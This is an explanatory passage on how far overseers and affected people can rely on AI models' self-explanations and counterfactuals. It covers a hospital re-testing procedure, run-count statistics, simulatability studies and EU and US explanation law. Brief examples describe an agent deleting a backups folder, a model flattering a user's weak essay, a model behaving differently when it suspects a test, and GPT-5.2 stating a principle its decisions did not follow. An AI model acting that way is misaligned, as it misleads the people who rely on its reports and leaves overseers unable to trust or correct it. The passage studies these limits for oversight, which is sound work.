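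## How far can oversight rely on these explanations?

Suppose a clinician reads in a model's output that it would have rated her patient as low risk if his blood pressure had been 110. She can test this claim, use it to predict how the model will rate other patients, or put it in the patient's file as an explanation of the rating. If she is going to test the claim anyway, an error would do little harm. If she puts it in the file, an error would leave a false statement there about a decision that affected him.

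Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plausible to Actionable* that researchers should judge self-explanations partly by whether they help people make better-informed decisions and act on them. Researchers would still need to test faithfulness, because nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. Herrewijnen and colleagues also suggest treating explanations as arguments for people to weigh. In medicine, a model could present the evidence for and against each possible diagnosis and leave the decision to the doctor. This works for claims about the patient, which a doctor can judge from her own knowledge, but her medical training doesn't help her check a claim about the model, such as "I would have said low risk at 110."

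### Testing a suggested change

Many of the small changes that language models suggest don't flip the decision, but this matters less when testing them is cheap. In each investigation of chatbot behavior, Karvonen and colleagues ran 5 to 15 experiments, with 30 responses to every edited prompt, and each investigation cost about $1–2.

Suppose the patient's record gives a blood pressure of 135 and a cholesterol level of 240, and the model's rating switches at a pressure of 125. The hospital could test the model's explanation like this:

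1. Ask for several changes. The model suggests a pressure of 130, a cholesterol level of 180, and a pressure of 110 combined with a cholesterol level of 200.
2. Re-test each suggestion 20 times, always in a fresh context. Only the combined change gets a low-risk rating.
3. Try each part of that change alone. A pressure of 110 works by itself and a cholesterol level of 200 doesn't, so the hospital drops the cholesterol.
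4. Shrink what remains. Pressures of 120 and 125 work, but 126 and 127 don't.
5. Make an irrelevant edit of the same size. Going from 135 to 125 replaces one digit, so the hospital restores the original pressure and replaces one digit of the patient's file number instead. The rating stays high.
6. Confirm the result with new runs of the original record, the record with a pressure of 125 and the record with the irrelevant edit.

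The clinician gets the answer 125, which the model never suggested. Without step 3, she might have concluded that cholesterol mattered. Step 5 guards against flips that almost any edit would have caused. Rastogi's control sentences showed that such flips can happen.

A change with more parts takes longer to test. Four parts have 14 smaller combinations, but the hospital needn't try them all. It can leave out one part at a time, restoring it only if the change stops working. This takes four tests and normally leaves only the parts that the change needs, although a different combination might have worked with fewer parts.

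### How many runs are enough?

If a change flips the decision in a share p of runs, it will flip it in all of n independent runs with probability pⁿ. For p = 0.86 and n = 20, this is 0.049. So if the decision flips in all 20 runs, the hospital can be 95% confident that the true flip rate is above 86%.

| Runs, if every one flips | With 95% confidence, the true flip rate is above |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
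| 5 | 54% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 20 | 86% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 299 | 99% |

The same arithmetic works for the irrelevant edit. If it flips the decision in none of 59 runs, we can be 95% confident that its true flip rate is below 5%.

A single failure makes a noticeable difference. With 19 flips in 20 runs, the hospital can only say that the flip rate is above 78%, and it would need 92 flips in 93 runs to say that the rate is above 95%. The hospital should also decide on the number of runs in advance, because stopping when the results look good makes it more likely to be misled by luck.

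The new runs in step 6 are necessary because a search selects changes that did well, and some of them did well by chance. If ten changes each flip the decision 86% of the time, there is about a 40% chance that at least one of them flips it in all 20 of its runs.

The whole procedure takes 357 runs, with 20 for each test in steps 2 to 4 and 59 for each of the three records in step 6. That is within the range of the CHIVE investigations, and a one-word rating is much shorter than a chatbot's reply.

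In the example, the rating switches abruptly at 125. If the switch is gradual instead, the hospital should set the required flip rate beforehand and tell the clinician what it is.

Repeating the same text many times doesn't show whether the result depends on wording. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that models can be sensitive to spacing, capital letters and punctuation, so removing a comma can change an answer. The hospital should therefore spread its runs over several wordings of the question. Herrewijnen and colleagues also warn that deleting information can be a poor test. Models may still predict a sentiment after someone removes every word that expresses one, because they fall back on what they learned in training. Replacing a blood pressure of 135 with 125 is therefore a safer test than removing the reading from the record.

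### Decisions that nobody can usefully re-test

Suppose an AI agent deletes a folder of backups after six hours of work, then says it would have kept the folder if the label had said "in use". If the developer saved everything the agent had read and done up to that point, an overseer can replay the final step in a copy of the system with only the label changed. This tests only the final decision, though a different label might also have changed what the agent did hours earlier. If the developer saved nothing, the overseer cannot recreate the decision, because the files and websites the agent relied on may have changed.

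Rare actions take many replays to test, even with a full record. If the agent deletes the folder in only 1% of replays, the overseer needs about 300 replays for a 95% chance of seeing at least one deletion. She then needs about 300 more with the new label, all without a deletion, to say with the same confidence that the rate has fallen below 1%.

A re-test is least informative about motives that the model didn't state. Suppose a model praises a weak essay because it tends to please its user. That tendency isn't written in the prompt, so an overseer can't delete it. She could delete the user's remark that he wrote the essay himself. If the praise stops, she has found a trigger, but if it continues, the model may still be trying to please him for some other reason. If the suspected motive is that the model thinks it is being tested, the re-test may make it think so again. Tools that read a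 model's activations are an alternative to re-testing, but they did not improve predictions in CHIVE.

In such cases the overseer has only the explanation and whatever she can infer from the model's other behavior. Herrewijnen and colleagues accept that self-explanations are not enough for high-stakes systems that act without human supervision, and that these systems also need monitoring and stronger guarantees of reliability.

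### Predicting the model's other decisions

An untested explanation may still help people predict what a model will do. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* measures this by simulatability, which is how well an observer can predict the model's decisions on related inputs after reading an explanation.

In the experiment, a model reads a case, answers a yes-or-no question about it and explains its answer. A second language model, the observer, sees the case and the answer and predicts how the first model will answer a similar case, once without the explanation and once with it. The similar cases come from the same dataset and differ from the original in at most two features, so they describe realistic people.

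The measure is normalized simulatability gain (NSG):

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

NSG is the improvement in observers' accuracy divided by the largest improvement possible. An NSG of 1 means that observers who read the explanations predict perfectly, 0 means that the explanations don't help, and a negative value means that they make predictions worse. For Qwen3 32B, explanations raised the observers' accuracy from 71.18% to 81.44%, so its NSG is (0.8144 − 0.7118)/(1 − 0.7118) = 0.356.

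The researchers tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases, 1,000 from each of seven datasets. The datasets cover heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer, employees who leave their jobs, income, bank marketing and moral dilemmas for self-driving cars. They averaged the results over five observer models. Every model's explanations helped overall, with NSG between 11.0% and 36.5%. These are some of the results:

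| Model that explains itself | Observers' accuracy without explanation | With explanation | NSG | Cases where all five observers were wrong after reading it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Qwen3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% | 7.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
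| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6% | 82.4% | 30.8% | 5.8% |

Very small models explained themselves poorly, but beyond a modest size, larger models were not clearly better. Gemma 3 4B scored highest. Short explanations written for users helped observers more than the Qwen3 models' full reasoning, which was about five times as long.

Some models answer inconsistently, which limits how well anyone can predict them. An observer who knew each model's most likely answer to every question would reach an NSG of 77.8% for Qwen3 32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B. Randomness therefore explains only a small part of the gap between these models' actual scores and 100%. The researchers add that a fully faithful explanation would mention when the model was unsure of its answer, and they never saw an explanation that did this.

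### Explanations that mislead every observer

In 5.8% to 15.1% of cases, depending on the model, all five observers predicted wrongly after reading the explanation. The researchers call these explanations highly misleading. Some of the observers might have been wrong without the explanation too, so these percentages don't show how many errors the explanations caused.

In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between staying on course, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It stayed on course, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved and killed the men. Anyone who believed the stated principle would have predicted that it would stay on course again. The swap is a small counterfactual change that flips the decision, and it reveals an influence missing from the explanation.

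On the income task, explanations were more often highly misleading when the two people differed in education or occupation, but not when they differed in race, sex or age. This suggests that the models had trouble describing how they used complicated factors, more than that they were hiding a bias. But the models had no clear incentive to mislead anyone in these tests, and the researchers say it is unknown how the results would carry over to models that have one.

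Averages can also hide areas where the explanations make predictions worse. NSG averaged 42.8% on diabetes but 6.0% on the moral dilemmas, where Gemma 3 12B scored −30.4%. An overseer who trusted that model's explanations because of its overall score would have made worse predictions about the dilemmas than if she had ignored them.

### How much of the help comes from self-knowledge?

An explanation might help an observer just by pointing out which facts a sensible person would consider. To test this, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a different family's model that had given the same answer. They used the three strongest models in each of five families.

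| Family | NSG with the model's own explanation | With another model's explanation | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 points |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 points |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 points |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 points |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 points |

A model's own explanation was better in every family. This is evidence of some privileged access and counts against Herrewijnen and colleagues' claim that language models lack access to the processes behind their outputs. Part of the advantage could come from a model having seen its own written reasoning, but the Gemma 3 models also had an advantage, and they don't reason before answering.

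An outside model's explanation gave observers about nine-tenths of the benefit of the model's own explanation. Most of the gain therefore doesn't require special self-knowledge, so a high NSG is weak evidence that the model could identify exactly where its decision would change.

### Useful on average, wrong at the boundary

Mayne and colleagues found that models rarely identify the smallest change that would flip their decisions. Their explanations may still help observers, because most cases are not close to the decision boundary.

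Suppose 19 patients are alike except for their blood pressures, which run from 90 to 180 in steps of 5. The model rates those at 125 or below as low risk. An observer who knows only that the patient at 135 is high risk might predict high risk for everyone. Her predictions improve if the model's explanation gives a pressure that would change the rating and she treats that pressure as the cutoff.

| What the observer believes | Correct predictions | NSG |
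|---|---|---|
| Everyone is high risk | 11 of 19 | – |
| The rating switches at 110 | 16 of 19 | 62.5% |
| The rating switches at 130 | 18 of 19 | 87.5% |

Both explanations help a great deal, although neither gives the right switching point. The observer's errors are all near the boundary, which is where the smallest change a clinician asks about lies. The explanation "130" gets the higher NSG but is invalid, since the model still rates a patient at 130 as high risk. NSG is higher for explanations closer to the boundary, even if they fall on the wrong side of it, so it can't replace a re-test.

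The experiment couldn't have detected such errors, because the researchers grouped numbers into broad categories. A heart patient was described as "between 40 and 50 years old" with "normal blood pressure", so no observer had to predict whether the rating would switch at a blood pressure of 125 or 130. The models also explained their answers in general and didn't have to name a change that would flip them.

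Part of the gain came from reducing observers' tendency to predict changes that didn't happen. When the model gave the same answer to both cases, observers who hadn't read the explanation wrongly predicted a change 17% to 39% of the time, compared with 12% to 20% for those who had read it. An explanation can help in this way by showing that a difference is unimportant, even if it doesn't show how large a difference would have to be to change the answer.

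More capable observers benefited less from explanations, which removed about a third of the errors made by the three weaker observers but less than a quarter of those made by GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. Karvonen and colleagues' strongest readers did better without explanations. An overseer who uses a strong model to predict another model's decisions may therefore gain little from also asking for explanations.

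### Human readers became more confident than accurate

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) ran a similar test with 28 people. Participants saw GPT-4's answer to a yes-or-no question and predicted its answer to a related one, first without its explanation and then with it. They also rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

Participants' average confidence in their predictions rose from 3.21 to 4.38, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. That is 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which could be chance. An overseer who also became much more confident without predicting much better might check the model less often.

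Explanations helped language models in the same study far more, raising a weaker judge's average accuracy by about 30 percentage points and a stronger judge's by about 15. The judges could decline to predict, so part of the gain may come from their making more predictions. On the questions that people also answered, a judge agreed with the human predictions only about 60% of the time. Results from language-model observers, including those in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, may therefore be weak evidence about human overseers.

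The participants' written comments help show when the explanations were useful. Participants did well when GPT-4 had stated a criterion that also applied to the new question. They had more trouble when the new question changed a condition that the explanation hadn't discussed. For example, GPT-4 had explained that a dealer could buy a Boeing 737-800 "if all conditions align", and one participant couldn't tell how it would answer once a condition had changed. On questions that reversed an assumption of the original, accuracy was 36% without explanations and 40% with them, both worse than random guessing. Some explanations also persuaded people to abandon a correct prediction. One participant read a comparison between mail carriers and more dangerous jobs and wrongly concluded that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous.

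This study was small and used an old model, and its questions were mostly about general knowledge rather than decisions about people. But participants' predictions were least accurate when a condition was reversed, even after they had read a general explanation, and counterfactual explanations are about such reversals. An overseer who wants to know what would happen if one fact were different should ask about that fact directly, then test the answer by changing the fact and running the model again.

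### What the law requires for the person affected

People who receive a decision usually can't run the model, so an explanation may be their only account of the decision. EU and US law both require some kind of account, but neither requires a minimal counterfactual.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of certain automated decisions. The leading judgment on this right is the Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22, which concerned an automated credit assessment. According to the Court's press release, the organisation responsible must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how; handing over an algorithm is not enough. The Court adds that it "could" be appropriate to tell her how far a variation in her data would have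 led to a different result.

That describes a counterfactual explanation, but the word "could" makes it one suitable method rather than a requirement. Relying on an untested self-generated counterfactual to comply would be risky. If the model claims that 130 would have been low enough but the rating switches at 125, the explanation misdescribes the procedure actually applied. An answer of "110" would be true, but it would give the patient a poor idea of how far his data would have had to vary. A counterfactual that had been tested and shrunk toward the smallest change that flips the rating would do much better on this point, although it might still need a description of the other data the model used.

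Article 86 of the EU's AI Act creates a separate right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*). The right covers most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III. A person can use it if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on her and she believes it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. It does not apply where other EU law already provides the same right.

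The date from which people can use this right is less clear. The Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026, and Holistic AI's *Article 113*, which reproduces the amended timetable, lists no exception for Article 86. But under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk don't start until 2 December 2027. Article 86 has no provision on whether a person can rely on it before then, so someone refused by an AI system in December 2026 can't be sure of having this right.

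Under the same regulation, the Act applies to high-risk systems already in use before that date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design changes.

Even a valid counterfactual would probably not satisfy Article 86 alone. Our loan applicant can't tell from "With £18,000 less debt, you would have been approved" whether a model made the decision or only advised a member of staff. The statement also gives just one change that would have been enough, which may not cover the main elements of the decision. An untested counterfactual may also be false. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that explanations under Article 86 must enable people to challenge decisions effectively.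 A false explanation could lead the applicant to spend her appeal disputing a fact that made no difference.

### Principal reasons are not counterfactuals

In the United States, Regulation B requires a lender that refuses credit to state its specific and principal reasons. These reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered", as quoted in a 2024 federal notice on govinfo. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) amended the regulation in April 2026. According to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, the main changes removed the "effects test", under which a neutral policy could count as discrimination because of its results, and narrowed the rules on discouraging applicants and on special credit programs. That summary lists no change to the duty to give reasons.

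If changing only an applicant's sex flips the decision, that is evidence of direct reliance on sex, which the law still prohibits after the amendment. This counterfactual test misses reliance through a proxy, and the amended regulation no longer treats unequal results as discrimination in themselves.

The factors that counted most heavily against an applicant can be completely different from the changes that would get her approved. Suppose Regulation B applied to our lender, and the lender compared our applicant with people who score exactly 56 points. That group's average figures are invented.

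| Feature | Our applicant | Average at 56 points | Points she lost by comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 24 | 32 | 8 |
| Years in the job | 2 | 5 | 6 |
| Income | £30,000 | £34,000 | 4 |
| Debt | £20,000 | £20,000 | 0 |

Her debt is average for someone who only just gets a loan, so by this method it isn't a reason for the refusal. Yet paying off £18,000 of it would have got her approved. The lender could give her that advice as well as the principal reasons, but not instead of them.

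An untested self-generated counterfactual is even less suitable as a statement of reasons, because it may name a factor that the model didn't use. Re-testing can show that a factor affects the decision, but the lender needs a method that compares all the factors to find out how heavily each one counted.

According to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*, the lawmakers who extended the Act in 1976 thought applicants would benefit from learning the real reason for a refusal, such as a recent change of job. An applicant who also wants to know what would get her approved needs a change that has been tested. Someone checking that advice should ask whether making the change would reverse the decision, rather than whether the stated reason sounds correct. Arunkumar V's better judges did well on the first question.

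A lender that gives applicants tested counterfactuals should keep the exact input, the model version, the wording of the question and the results of every run. If a rejected applicant disputes the explanation a year later, a court or regulator could then repeat the test on the original model, even if the lender has since replaced it.
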